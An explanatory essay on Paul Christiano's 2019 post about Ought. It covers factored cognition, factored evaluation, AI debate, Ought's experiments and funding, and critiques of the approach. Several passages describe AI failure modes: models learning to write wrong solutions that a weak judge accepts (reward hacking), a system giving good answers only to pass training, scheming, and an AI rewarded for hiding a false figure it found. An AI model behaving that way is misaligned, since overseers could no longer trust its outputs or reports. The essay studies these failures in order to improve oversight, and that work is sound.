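# "Ought: why it matters and ways to help" and the case for factored cognition research

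## What factored cognition is and how factored evaluation works

On 25 July 2019, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), published "Ought: why it matters and ways to help" on the forum LessWrong. Ought was a small nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, and Christiano was a donor and board member. He asked readers to donate, apply to be Ought's web developer, or take paid work as participants in its experiments.

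Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought to "leverage machine learning to help people think", according to *Ought — General Support (2018)*, Open Philanthropy's account of an early grant it made to Ought. A machine learning system trains by producing an output, receiving a score for it, and changing in whatever way raises the score. The rules of Go provide that score, but the obstacle to Ought's mission is that nobody has one for many of the questions people care about.

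Stuhlmüller explained the difficulty at EA Global in June 2019 with the example of someone choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. One adviser recommends against surgery because the possible complications outweigh the benefits. Another recommends it because it pays for itself over ten years. The patient can't tell which answer is better. Waiting for the outcome takes years, and even then it may be hard to interpret. Checking the advisers' reasoning is no easier, because they know more than the patient does. Suppose also that the advisers don't care about the patient and want only the highest score the patient will give them. Stuhlmüller's problem was how to arrange the scoring so that such advisers are as helpful as ones who do care.

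When a goal is hard to measure, people usually score something measurable that tends to go along with it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of using reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit. An agent trained hard enough on reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

### Thinking in small pieces

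Ought's approach was factored cognition, which means doing a complex thinking task by splitting it into small parts, each done by someone with little context. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. There are some questions you can answer in fifteen minutes at a computer. You could answer many more if, during those minutes, you could hand tasks to a hundred copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but run so fast that their answers come back at once. Each copy could then have a hundred copies of its own, and so on. Which questions would still be out of reach?

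Factored cognition limits each person's time and context far more than ordinary division of labour does. In a law firm, the partner in charge knows the whole case, and the associate who writes the section on damages may spend a month on it, free to read anything and talk to anyone. In his 2018 talk *Factored Cognition*, Stuhlmüller described isolated "workspaces", each with one question and one person who works on it for perhaps fifteen minutes. That person can write notes, reply, or ask subquestions, which go to other people in other workspaces. A question about a whole book can include a pointer to the book, which the recipient opens a little at a time.

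Each person sees only what is in the workspace so that its record contains everything that went into the step, and a machine can learn from it. The method is doubtful because this rule also keeps any one person from building up unrecorded understanding, which a lot of human thinking seems to need. Stuhlmüller's own example of a hard case was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has solved dozens of easier problems and acquired a feel for the concepts. Strangers working for fifteen minutes each would have to replace that feel with something written down, and Stuhlmüller was not sure how. In a later comment on the talk, Stuhlmüller described factored cognition as the research question of whether and how complex thinking can be broken into small, meaningful pieces. Even if it can, someone would still need a way to train a safe AI with the pieces.

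### Two training methods that depend on it

Iterated amplification, Christiano's own proposal, is one such way. A person receives a question, thinks of useful subquestions, has copies of an AI answer them, and combines the answers into a reply. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, for instance, the person might ask separately about costs, usefulness and risks, and each of those questions splits further. The AI then trains to imitate the replies that the person and the copies produce as a team. At the start the AI answers at random, so the team is no better than the person alone. Once the AI has learned the person's answers to easy questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. The AI then learns those answers too, and the process repeats, with the team staying slightly ahead of the AI.

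All of this assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the AI does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the gain can be small, because the AI still has something to learn from ten copies that do 10 percent better than one. But their experiments used toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program split them up. They said these experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real questions, which Ought set out to study with human participants.

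The other method is debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs to win debates in which they take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the winner. They hypothesized that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. In one of their examples, a debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below a million. The judge can't count them, so Alice must also state how many are in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in turn. After about twenty rounds, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

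In principle, amplification works through all the subquestions, while a debate follows only the branch that the debaters dispute. Both require someone to break a hard question into pieces that a person can judge, so that correct judgments of the pieces together give a correct answer to the whole question.

### From producing answers to judging them

Ought's first experiments used factored generation, which uses factored cognition to produce an answer. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, which uses factored cognition to decide which of several given answers is best. (Some writing from that period uses "factored cognition" to mean only factored generation.) Ought gave an example of the difference in an October 2019 update. In a generation experiment, a participant might see the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and have to return a list. In the evaluation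 version, the participant sees the same question with two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat", and has to say which is better.

Ought gave four reasons for the change. If experts can already answer a question well, rebuilding their ability from small tasks is wasted effort. The same is true of a machine learning system trained in the ordinary way, as long as someone can grade its output. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, though this is a weaker reason for the questions Ought cared about most. People can't check advice about eye surgery the way they check a Sudoku, so the evaluation itself needs to be split into smaller tasks.

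The third reason is that, in Ought's experience, splitting up the production of an answer leads to enormous trees of subquestions. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) reported that reading questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up this way. To save time, Ought had tried using "oracles", participants with full information who answered whole branches directly so that the others could work on the difficult ones. If an adversary chooses which branches to open, and wins by finding one where the splitting fails, this setup is already close to factored evaluation.

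The last reason concerns training. Factored generation produces demonstrations of good answers, which are enough for a system that can copy them exactly, but most systems can't. Suppose the demonstration lists five nouns, and the system returns four of them on one attempt and all five plus a verb on the next. Evaluation ranks these two attempts, which the demonstration alone doesn't do, and the result can be used directly as a reward. Ought still expected that working systems would probably use both generation and evaluation.

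### The contest, step by step

The procedure in Christiano's post is a contest over a text, and it runs as follows.

1. The experimenters choose a question about a long article. Two experts may read all of it. The judge may read only a few hundred characters.
2. The honest expert gives a good answer. The malicious expert gives one that sounds plausible but that anyone who had read the whole article would recognise as wrong.
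3. The judge, who can't yet tell them apart, asks a subquestion, such as "What's the best reason to think that answer A is better than answer B?"
4. The honest expert answers it. The malicious expert can let that subanswer stand or propose a rival.
5. If there is a rival, the contest starts again one level down. Another judge sees the subquestion and the two subanswers, may ask further subquestions, and picks one.
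6. The winning subanswer goes back up to the judge who asked for it. Eventually some judge has to choose without asking anything more, and from there the verdicts travel up to the root question.

When the answers are too long to read, the judge gets a compact version and expands parts of it as needed. In Ought's version, neither expert could misquote the article or lie about where a quotation appeared, so the quotations were one thing the judges could trust.

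The malicious expert wins if judges accept bad subanswers that lead the top judge to the wrong answer. A lie that a judge believes doesn't count unless it changes the top judge's answer.

Suppose a magazine runs an 8,000-word article about a city that made its buses free for a year. The root question is whether the author thinks the city should keep them free. The honest expert says no, because the author would rather spend the money on more frequent buses. The malicious expert says yes, because the author thinks the rise in passengers justified the cost. Dana, the top judge, has read almost none of the article and finds both answers believable. She asks, "What does the author conclude from the rise in passengers?"

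The experts disagree again, so the subquestion goes to a second judge, Lee. The honest expert says the author thinks the rise achieved little, and quotes "Most of the new passengers used to walk." The malicious expert says the author takes the rise as proof that free fares work, and quotes "The mayor calls the figures proof that free fares work." Lee notices that the mayor is not the author and picks the honest subanswer. Dana receives it, sees that it fits only one of her two answers, and chooses correctly.

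In a second run, a more skillful malicious expert quotes a genuine sentence in the author's own voice: "It is hard to argue with a third more passengers." The next sentence in the article is "I will try," but Lee hasn't seen it. Lee has two quotations to choose between, one giving a fact about passengers and the other seeming to state the author's conclusion, and he chooses the second. This leads Dana to believe that the author thinks free fares work. She reasons well from this but picks the wrong answer, so the malicious expert wins even though Dana made no mistake she could have noticed.

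Lee could have asked whether the author goes on to dispute that sentence, and a third judge would have settled the matter in seconds. Even when the honest expert is right and the evidence is in the article, some judge has to think of the question that brings out that evidence, at each point where the malicious expert attacks. Small error rates also add up. If a top answer depends on ten subanswers and each judge is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right only about 60 percent of the time.

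### Why the judge may not read the article

Dana could answer the question about the buses herself if she had an hour with the article, but the experimenters don't allow it. They restrict her because they couldn't directly study the situation they care about, in which an AI knows things that it can't explain to a person in any reasonable time. Irving and colleagues faced the same problem in 2018, when existing systems were mostly weaker than people. They suggested giving the debaters information that the judge can't see, so that greater knowledge substitutes for better thinking. Ought created its experts in the same way, by having people read something that the judge had not. At first it had instead limited each participant's time to about 90 seconds per workspace, but the frantic pace seemed to make the problem harder than necessary, and Ought came to prefer limiting characters.

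A large practical advantage of this arrangement is that anyone who reads the whole article can check whether the judge chose correctly. Christiano called the reading limit artificial and meant it as a warm-up. Stuhlmüller hoped to increase the difference in knowledge later, with experts who had read a whole book or who knew physics when the judge did not.

Later work on debate gives some reason to think that hiding a text from the judge creates an easy version of the problem. A judge who lacks a passage can gain simply because someone quotes the right part of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's advantage over a single AI adviser in such experiments shrinks when the judge can see the passage too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that without hidden information, debate did not significantly beat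 asking the weaker AI judge directly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore favours experiments in which the stronger side has an advantage in several abilities, such as logical reasoning and factual knowledge, as well as in what it has read.

A malicious expert can also cheat by hiding a flaw where the honest expert can't find it, though this is hard to do when the question is about an article. If the malicious expert misrepresents the bus story, the honest expert can look up the sentence that exposes the lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a dishonest debater who splits an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of them false. The opponent may know that there is a flaw somewhere but be unable to find it, and so have nothing to show the judge.

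## Christiano's argument, his requests and the response

Christiano gave his reasons for backing Ought in four short paragraphs. Laid out as premises, they run as follows.

1. Training a machine learning system on a measurable objective gives, at best, something that behaves like an expert with an incentive to do well on that objective.
2. Alignment therefore needs an objective that makes it worthwhile for experts to reveal what they know.
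3. Human experts are a useful stand-in for powerful AI, so people can test such an objective before the AI exists.
4. Factored evaluation may supply the objective, and it should be working well at scale before AI systems are able to take part.
5. Even if factored evaluation turns out not to matter for alignment, it would favour AI that helps with long-term problems, and it would teach society something about how to delegate hard work.

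Christiano hedged most of this. He wrote that finding such an objective "seems like a critical step" and called factored evaluation a major part of his "current best-guess" about how to address alignment.

### Goals that differ from the objective

Christiano's comparison of a trained system to an expert applied only "in the best case". He left out what he called "misaligned learned optimization", in which the system pursues a goal other than the objective.

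Suppose a bank trains an AI adviser, and factored evaluation works so well that bad advice never gets a good score. Training might produce an adviser that tries to give good advice, or one that has a different goal and gives good advice only to get through training. Both would give the same answers while they are being scored, so their scores wouldn't distinguish them, and a better judge wouldn't help because there would be no bad answers to catch.

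Ought could therefore have succeeded completely and left this problem unsolved. One proposal was to look inside the system. Chris Olah hoped that researchers could audit neural networks this way and catch bad reasoning. The Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of alignment research, summarized Olah's views in the same issue that covered Ought's October 2019 update.

### Whether economics already has an answer

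Suppose an AI reviews a company's accounts and finds a false figure. If the person who scores the review can't tell it's false and prefers a clean report, training rewards the AI for not reporting the problem, and the owner never learns what the AI found.

One LessWrong reader objected that this problem is not unique to AI. Getting experts to reveal what they know is a crucial step in designing almost any institution, the reader argued, so there should already be a large literature and experiments on it. The reader found no references to such work on Ought's website and asked whether Ought planned to collaborate with academics.

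Christiano agreed that economists have written a great deal about principal-agent problems, in which one party (the principal) relies on another whose interests may differ. But he said this work usually assumes that the principal can find out the truth or see how a decision turned out, even if only partly or at some cost. For instance, a firm that wants to make money can look at its profits. He knew of no economic work on cases without such an external check, apart from negative results that economists use to justify different assumptions. He also suspected that economists hadn't fully answered the easier version, with expensive monitoring and some malicious experts, but he was much less sure of that and said someone would have to ask them.

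He then wrote that existing institutions rely on experts they trust, a principal who understands the area, someone trustworthy who can follow an expert's reasoning when it is properly explained, or the ability to watch outcomes and see what works. Christiano didn't know of any institution that does well without at least one of these, and he expected all of them to break down quickly with powerful AI.

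Ought was trying to use factored evaluation to judge AI reasoning that is too long for any one person to follow. The method is to find someone who can follow each step, then combine their verdicts.

The reply explains well why ordinary incentive contracts wouldn't apply to this case, but it is weaker as a survey of economics because it relies on what Christiano happened to know. In Ought's experiments, the experimenters could check the truth by reading the article, so economists who study costly monitoring might have had useful advice on the experiments even if Christiano was right about the long run. By October 2019 Ought had assembled a review board of ten academics, including professors at Stanford, Harvard and Wharton, though it described their role as advising on how to run experiments.

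### What people can show about AI

How much experiments with people can show about AI depends on which side wins.

If contractors playing the malicious expert keep fooling the judges, a system that argues better than the contractors will presumably fool the judges too, unless the judges were inexperienced and would improve with training. Repeated wins for the honest expert are much weaker evidence. Ought wanted a setup in which the judge picks the honest answer however capable the malicious expert is. As Shah pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter, this has to hold for every malicious strategy, and people may not find the best ones. Ought tried to compensate by giving the malicious expert advantages that the honest expert lacked. This makes a win for the honest expert more impressive, but nobody knows how large a handicap would match the difference between a contractor and a very capable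 AI.

A system in training may also stumble on a flaw in the judging that no person would have thought of. A contractor thinks of a few tricks and tries them over an evening, while a system trained by reinforcement learning makes millions of attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In a separate discussion of Ought's switch to factored evaluation, another forum user raised this worry with Christiano and suggested that imitating people might be safer.

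Christiano answered that the flaws need fixing anyway. He argued that a competitive AI has to be able to search through many possible actions for the one that scores best, both in training and in use, so a flaw in the scoring would cause trouble in use too. The other user thought the two searches differed because an overseer can adapt a search to the situation, for instance by limiting how many options it considers, whereas the search in training is blind and its designers have to choose all the safeguards in advance. Human experiments can't settle this disagreement, because no human participant searches on that scale.

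The judges pose a similar difficulty, because an AI judge may make mistakes that a person wouldn't. Christiano said his approach could involve training AI systems to replace the people in Ought's experiments, and Ought was already exploring how well a machine could do the judge's job on simple questions. Ought also ran a few small machine learning projects alongside the human experiments, partly to keep those experiments relevant to what AI systems would eventually need.

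### Testing the method in time

Christiano expected to revise the scheme substantially as the experiments went on, and perhaps to reject it. He wanted to do this early, because there would be less room for error once AI systems were powerful.

That is a good reason to run experiments that might fail, if the failures are informative. When a judge picks the wrong answer, the method may be at fault, but the judge may also have asked a poor question, or the honest expert may have missed the best quotation. Ought could respond to any single failure by looking for a better strategy. Christiano didn't name a result that would have made him give up on factored evaluation.

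He also didn't say how much time he thought there was. Language models were soon able to do at least some research work. LessWrong's *Ought*, a page that collects posts about the nonprofit, includes a December 2020 invitation to test a research assistant based on the language model GPT-3. That was less than a year and a half after Christiano's post.

### If alignment needs something else

Christiano thought the work had value even if he was wrong about alignment. It is easier to delegate a job when you can see at once how well someone did it. In his example, it is much easier to hire someone to run a conference that gets a high approval rating than one that helps participants figure out how to get what they actually want. AI trained on quick feedback would have the same bias, and would become good at designing new technologies or manipulating people sooner than at helping humanity with long-term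 challenges. When Ought (2020) announced new donations the following February, it gave retweets and video views as examples of the rewards it was worried about.

Christiano was more confident that this was a real problem than that the current understanding of alignment was correct. He also thought it was worthwhile for a modest group to study how to delegate hard, open-ended work, though he said this wouldn't be his highest priority without the connection to AI.

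These arguments give a donor a reason to fund the work even if alignment turns out to depend on something other than good evaluation, because a working method for judging hard answers would still be useful. But they assume that the method works. If it doesn't, there will be no better-evaluated AI to help with long-term problems, and society will learn only that one way of delegating failed, which is a much smaller benefit. Even a working method might not favour good uses as strongly as Christiano hoped. A company that wanted to manipulate people could also use factored evaluation to get better answers to hard, open-ended questions, such as how to win over a particular group of voters.

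### What Christiano asked for

Christiano wanted readers with the right background to apply for a job as a senior web developer at Ought. Ought ran its experiments on Mosaic, a web application it had built, and needed someone to redesign it to handle different kinds of experiment and capture data better. The job required at least four to six years of building complex web applications from scratch, and experience managing a team of at least three to five other engineers. Ought offered market pay for the San Francisco Bay Area. Christiano thought taking the job was likely the most useful thing an experienced web developer could do for AI alignment at the time.

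Ought also needed contractors to play judges, honest experts and malicious experts, at $25 an hour. The work was remote and turn-based, so people could do it at any time of day. Ought expected skill with language to matter more than skill in mathematics or engineering. It wanted people who could work 5 to 20 hours a week for at least a few months, because they needed time to get good at the game.

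Finally, Christiano asked for donations to Ought, which was spending about $1 million a year. He called Ought "probably the best current opportunity" to turn extra money into AI safety, and said it was the main AI safety project he gave to.

He also roughly guessed that an hour from a "very competent and aligned" contractor (one who shares Ought's aims) does about as much good as a donation of $25 to $50, on top of the $25 wage. Someone who worked ten hours a week for twelve weeks would earn $3,000, and by this estimate their 120 hours of work would do as much good as a donation of $3,000 to $6,000. Ignoring tax, a person who could earn $50 to $75 an hour elsewhere would do as much good by taking that job, keeping $25 of each hour's pay and giving Ought the rest.

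Christiano didn't show how he arrived at these numbers. They apply to very competent people, so an average contractor would be worth less. They also make sense only if the work would otherwise not have been done, or would have gone to someone much worse. Once a project has more good applicants than places, one more applicant adds only the difference between their work and that of the person they displace, which may be close to nothing.

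### Christiano's own interests

Christiano disclosed near the top of the post that he was an Ought donor and board member. He doesn't appear to have had money to gain. Give Freely, a charity directory that draws on tax filings, lists him as an unpaid board member for a later year, and he gave $900,000 of the donations that Ought announced in 2020. Given the size of his donations, he probably believed what he wrote about Ought.

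Christiano had other reasons to want Ought to do well, though. It was testing an idea central to his own approach to alignment. He was also involved in the research, and Ought credited him and William Saunders, one of its researchers, with a strategy for judges to use in the experiments. As a board member he shared responsibility for the organisation, and each new donor would make it depend less on him.

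This makes the post good evidence about what Ought was doing, but weaker evidence that Ought was the best place for a reader's next donation. Open Philanthropy, the largest of the other funders, had partly relied on Christiano's opinion, so its support was not fully independent of his. One of the four reasons it gave for its 2018 grant was that he was excited by Ought's work "and we trust his judgement". He was a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy at the time and was funding Ought alongside it.

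The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people and projects working on risks to humanity's future, gave Ought $50,000. According to *April 2019* (2019), the fund's write-up of that round of grants, its managers thought Ought had a strong team and an interesting approach that was worth trying. They kept the grant small because they understood that Ought was having more trouble hiring people than finding money. They also wanted to help Ought find a broader range of donors, since almost all its funding came from two sources. If they were right about hiring, a reader who could do the developer's job could help Ought more than one who could donate a few thousand dollars.

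### How readers responded

Ought got more applications to participate than it could manage and temporarily took the posting down. A comment under the post described the response as "even greater than we expected". Christiano's figure of $25 to $50 an hour was therefore probably too high for anyone thinking of applying after that.

Ought was still looking for a web developer, preferably someone who could work from its San Francisco office, though it was open to remote work. By October it was advertising for an engineering team lead to run development of Mosaic2, a more flexible successor to Mosaic, and offering $5,000 to anyone who introduced the right candidate. Two contractors were helping with the software in the meantime.

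In the same month, Ought reported that more than 60 participants had been working a total of over 150 hours a week on its experiments. That is roughly two and a half hours each, half the minimum it had asked for in July, although a few people may have worked much more than the rest. At $25 an hour, 150 hours a week would cost close to $200,000 a year, about a fifth of what Ought was spending. Ought didn't say how many of the participants had come through Christiano's post, and it had been running experiments with people before he wrote it.

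The post drew little public discussion. It has 89 points and seven comments on LessWrong, and a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum has five comments. Apart from the exchange about economics, most of the comments were about practical matters such as the vacancies, a broken link and whether Mosaic was open-source. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, linked to the post in its *August 2019 Newsletter* (2019) without giving an opinion of it. A contractor for Ought later summarised its autumn report on the same forum, in *Progress Update October 2019* (2019), and got one reply, from a reader who was fascinated but didn't really know what factored generation and evaluation were.

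After reading the October report, Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that Ought had made "distinct progress" since its previous update, but that the experiments were still too exploratory to support any big conclusions. He was looking forward to the next update, which he hoped would have experiments powerful enough to support firmer conclusions.

### Ought's funding up to 2020

Open Philanthropy had given Ought $525,000 in 2018. In February 2020 Ought announced another $3.8 million, of which $2,593,333 came from Open Philanthropy and $900,000 from Christiano. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $150,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $100,000. Smaller donors gave a combined $40,559, about 1 percent of the total. Ought still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy and Christiano, who together supplied 92 percent.

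Open Philanthropy's share consisted of two grants, one of $1 million over two years from November 2019 and one of $1,593,333 in 2020. A committee set the size of the second grant by pooling its members' judgments, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020).

Nothing shows that Christiano's post brought in any of this money. The Long-Term Future Fund paid its $50,000 four months before the post was published. Open Philanthropy already funded Ought, and Daniel Dewey, who investigated its first grant, had said in 2018 that he would lean strongly toward renewing it if Ought's research impressed him, his colleagues and their technical advisors. At Ought's 2019 rate of spending, the $3.8 million would last nearly four years.

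## What the experiments found

One of Ought's early experiments was a relay. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that take both insight and code to solve. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor. Then a new player took over, knowing only what the earlier players had written down.

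The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. The relay looks much worse than a single person, but the average includes 15 problems that never got more than five players. Most players also worked on only a few problems, so they had little chance to improve. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient.

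The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because one line of code mishandled the first digit of a number. No player found the mistake in the ten minutes they had to study the program. Players got further when the notes ended with a task that made sense on its own. One problem about primes needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. On other problems, the same player opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step.

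The relay showed how much of a short turn players spend catching up on earlier work. It didn't test whether people can answer isolated subquestions, because players could read everything earlier players had written.

### Contests over music reviews

In 2019 Ought used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork for its contest between an honest and a malicious expert. The root question was what the reviewer thought of the album. A judge could read at most 650 characters, ask at most six questions, and trust only the quotations.

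By October, Ought had not shown that judges reliably chose the honest answer. Its update gave no win rate, so it's impossible to say how close the judges came.

Ought had expected players to discover good ways of questioning the experts once they had rules, feedback and a reason to win. Players found tactics, but many of these suited only this game or this kind of review. One tactic was to split each answer into separate claims and ask for evidence for each. Another was to ask the experts how likely each answer was to be the better one, and which parts of it might mislead. Ought thought none of the strategies was enough and decided that a few people needed to spend concentrated time finding better ones. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah took this as a reason to train the people who will oversee AI.

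Skilled participants also made mistakes. They sometimes misread a question or a passage, and one such slip could hand the malicious expert the win.

### Large trees and single mistakes

Evaluation trees grew too, although Ought had hoped they would be smaller than the trees for generation. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months without reaching a verdict on the root question. That tree had 42 subquestions, which would fill only two levels if every judge asked six (6 + 36).

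If each judge above the bottom level asks six subquestions, adding a third level below the top raises the total number of judgments from 43 to 259 (1 + 6 + 36 + 216). *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the general rule that checking everything at the bottom takes q^d queries, where q is the number of subquestions at each step and d is the number of levels. Here that is 6³, or 216.

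Ought's remedy was Most Interesting Branch, a version of the game in which the two experts agree on one path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. With three levels below the top, this leaves four judgments instead of 259.

Errors still add up. If each judge is independently right 95 percent of the time, all four are right only about 81 percent of the time. Ought planned to reduce such errors by ensembling, or giving the same step to several people and combining their judgments. With three people voting on each step, the majority is right 99.3 percent of the time, and all four majorities are right about 97 percent of the time. That takes twelve judgments, still far fewer than 259. But voting helps this much only if people make different mistakes, and a misleading quotation that fools one judge may well fool the other two.

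### Judging arguments about film reviews

Ought's next study, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), dropped the questions. An expert wrote out a whole argument in advance and other people judged its steps separately, so no judge had to think of the right question. This was similar to a strategy that had come out of the music experiments.

The expert, an Ought employee, read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then built a claim tree. At depth 0, the tree contains only the claim. At depth 1, quotations from the review support the claim directly. At depth 2, subclaims support the claim, and quotations support each subclaim. Another expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations.

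Each judge saw a single step and said how likely the claim was, given the evidence for it. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. Without any evidence, people did no better than chance.

Ought counted a claim as false if even one step was weak, however strong the others were. To decide whether a step was weak, it compared a chosen percentile of the judgments with a threshold. Suppose four people rate a step at 20, 50, 80 and 90 percent, and the threshold is 50 percent. The 25th percentile, a quarter of the way up the ranked judgments, is 42.5 percent, so the step fails and the claim counts as false. If Ought used the 50th percentile instead, which is 65 percent, the step would pass.

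The table shows the best results Ought found at each depth. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. Ought cared most about precision because it most wanted to avoid accepting false claims.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
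|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The perfect precision at depth 0 is based on two claims. Judges at depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than judges at depth 1, which is too small a difference to show that the extra level helped. Some judges at depth 2 also had more text to read.

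These figures overstate how well the method would work on new claims, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. Someone using the method on new claims would have to choose them without knowing the answers. For each depth, Ought picked the settings that gave the highest recall with precision above 0.80. At depth 2 these were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 percent, so with about 32 judgments per tree, one very doubtful judge could cause a claim to be rejected. At the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, precision fell to 0.60 and recall was 0.50. At the 50th percentile and a threshold of 75 percent, precision was again 0.60 and recall was only 0.25.

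The results depended so much on the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and on average gave even false claims more than a 50 percent chance of being true.

Some false claims were accepted because the evidence against them didn't fit in a short quotation. One was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Read alone, these phrases suggest teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as several remarks across the review suggest, but the other expert could quote only 200 characters to show this.

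In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually glad that the film's artistic treatment of history had spread. None of the subclaims supported the political part, but judges didn't notice, and no quotation could show that the support was missing.

Ought suggested letting the other expert answer with claims as well as quotations. A claim such as "These people are in their twenties" would have helped a judge in the first case, but someone would then have to check that claim too, which would make the tree larger. Ought hadn't tried this when it published the study.

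### Wentworth's objection

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at splitting up hard thinking, and that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people should know it. He called a large tree of people who pass subquestions down to one another "The Infinite Bureaucracy". In one of his examples, a business owner needs a contract from a lawyer. The lawyer knows the law and the owner knows the business, but Wentworth expected an owner who also knew the law to write a better contract than the two could together.

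Wentworth accepted that some work splits well, as on a production line. But he thought solving alignment this way would mean splitting a great many subproblems, and a single one that people can't split could ruin the result. If each subproblem independently had a 99 percent chance of splitting well, there would be only about a 7 percent chance that every subproblem in a tree of 259 did.

Shah replied that a tree of AI copies would have less office politics than a company because the copies would share a goal. They could also reuse one carefully designed way of working together, whereas a company has to teach its methods to each employee. Wentworth found the point about reuse convincing, but said it meant people should be testing such methods now, and credited Ought with doing some of this.

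Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that economists usually blame the inefficiency of organisations on their members' conflicting interests, so copies with the same interests might avoid much of it. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at startups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing. He also thought a persuasive mistake could spread up a tree even if everyone in it was honest, because people pass on what convinces them.

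Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, replied under the name jungofthewon that both sides could keep finding real-world examples forever. She was more interested in how alignment researchers should update their views on results, and asked what practices they could borrow from other fields, such as registering an experiment's design in advance. Wentworth answered that everyday experience offers far more evidence than new experiments and takes far fewer resources to gather. He added that the approach works only if "the large majority" of real-world thinking problems can be split up, so an endless supply of failures would be enough to show that it fails.

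Byun is right that a list of examples doesn't show what share of problems can be split. But her reply doesn't answer the objection, because Wentworth's argument requires only that a few important problems can't be split. Stuhlmüller objected that Wentworth had deliberately written the post as a one-sided rant, which left other people to correct its mistakes. Wentworth agreed, but thought the benefits were worth it.

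Wentworth cited the relay as support for his argument, but it is weak evidence. Before anyone played, Shah had predicted that ten minutes would be too short for the harder problems, and he would have been much more optimistic about thirty. The film study bears on the objection more directly. All the context that refuted the claim about high-school activists was in one film review, yet the experts couldn't get it to the judge. This was partly because rebuttals had to be quotations, so the case doesn't show that the problem couldn't be split. In 2022 Ought described the same difficulty with its early experiments in general. When one failed, it was hard to know whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better.

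One advantage of factored evaluation here is that judges need to settle only the points the experts dispute. But the malicious expert helps choose those points, and would do best to choose the ones that are hardest to break into smaller parts.

The question is still open for alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI is scheming, meaning secretly working toward its own goals. This decision is a small part of a safety assessment, but it still takes judgment, and a mistake could invalidate the whole assessment. Splitting a task helps if people can judge the parts more easily than the whole, and the paper leaves open how often that is true.

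### Language models in the human roles

Ought began trying language models in 2019 with GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. Ought built a system that took questions such as where a river ends, given only where it begins, split them into parts, searched Google for each part, and combined the results. The system answered about 30 percent of the questions in its test set correctly. On estimation problems, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, the model's way of splitting the question matched a person's only 15 percent of the time.

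By 2022 Ought was using newer models to assess clinical trials. To determine whether a study was double-blind, a system could check separately whether the participants knew who was getting the treatment and whether the researchers knew. In the smallest subtasks, a model only had to determine whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo. This was mainly factored generation, with no competing answers to judge.

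The most informative later experiment on training used a method related to factored evaluation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as its reward. When this judge saw only the solution, rewards kept rising while the answers got worse, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the same model was also trained as a critic and the judge saw its critique, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

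This is evidence that an opponent can protect a weak judge during training, which Ought's human experiments couldn't provide. It also supports the worry that models will learn to exploit flaws in the judging. In early runs the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, and the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. However, they didn't split the judging into smaller steps, so the judge read the whole solution and the whole critique.

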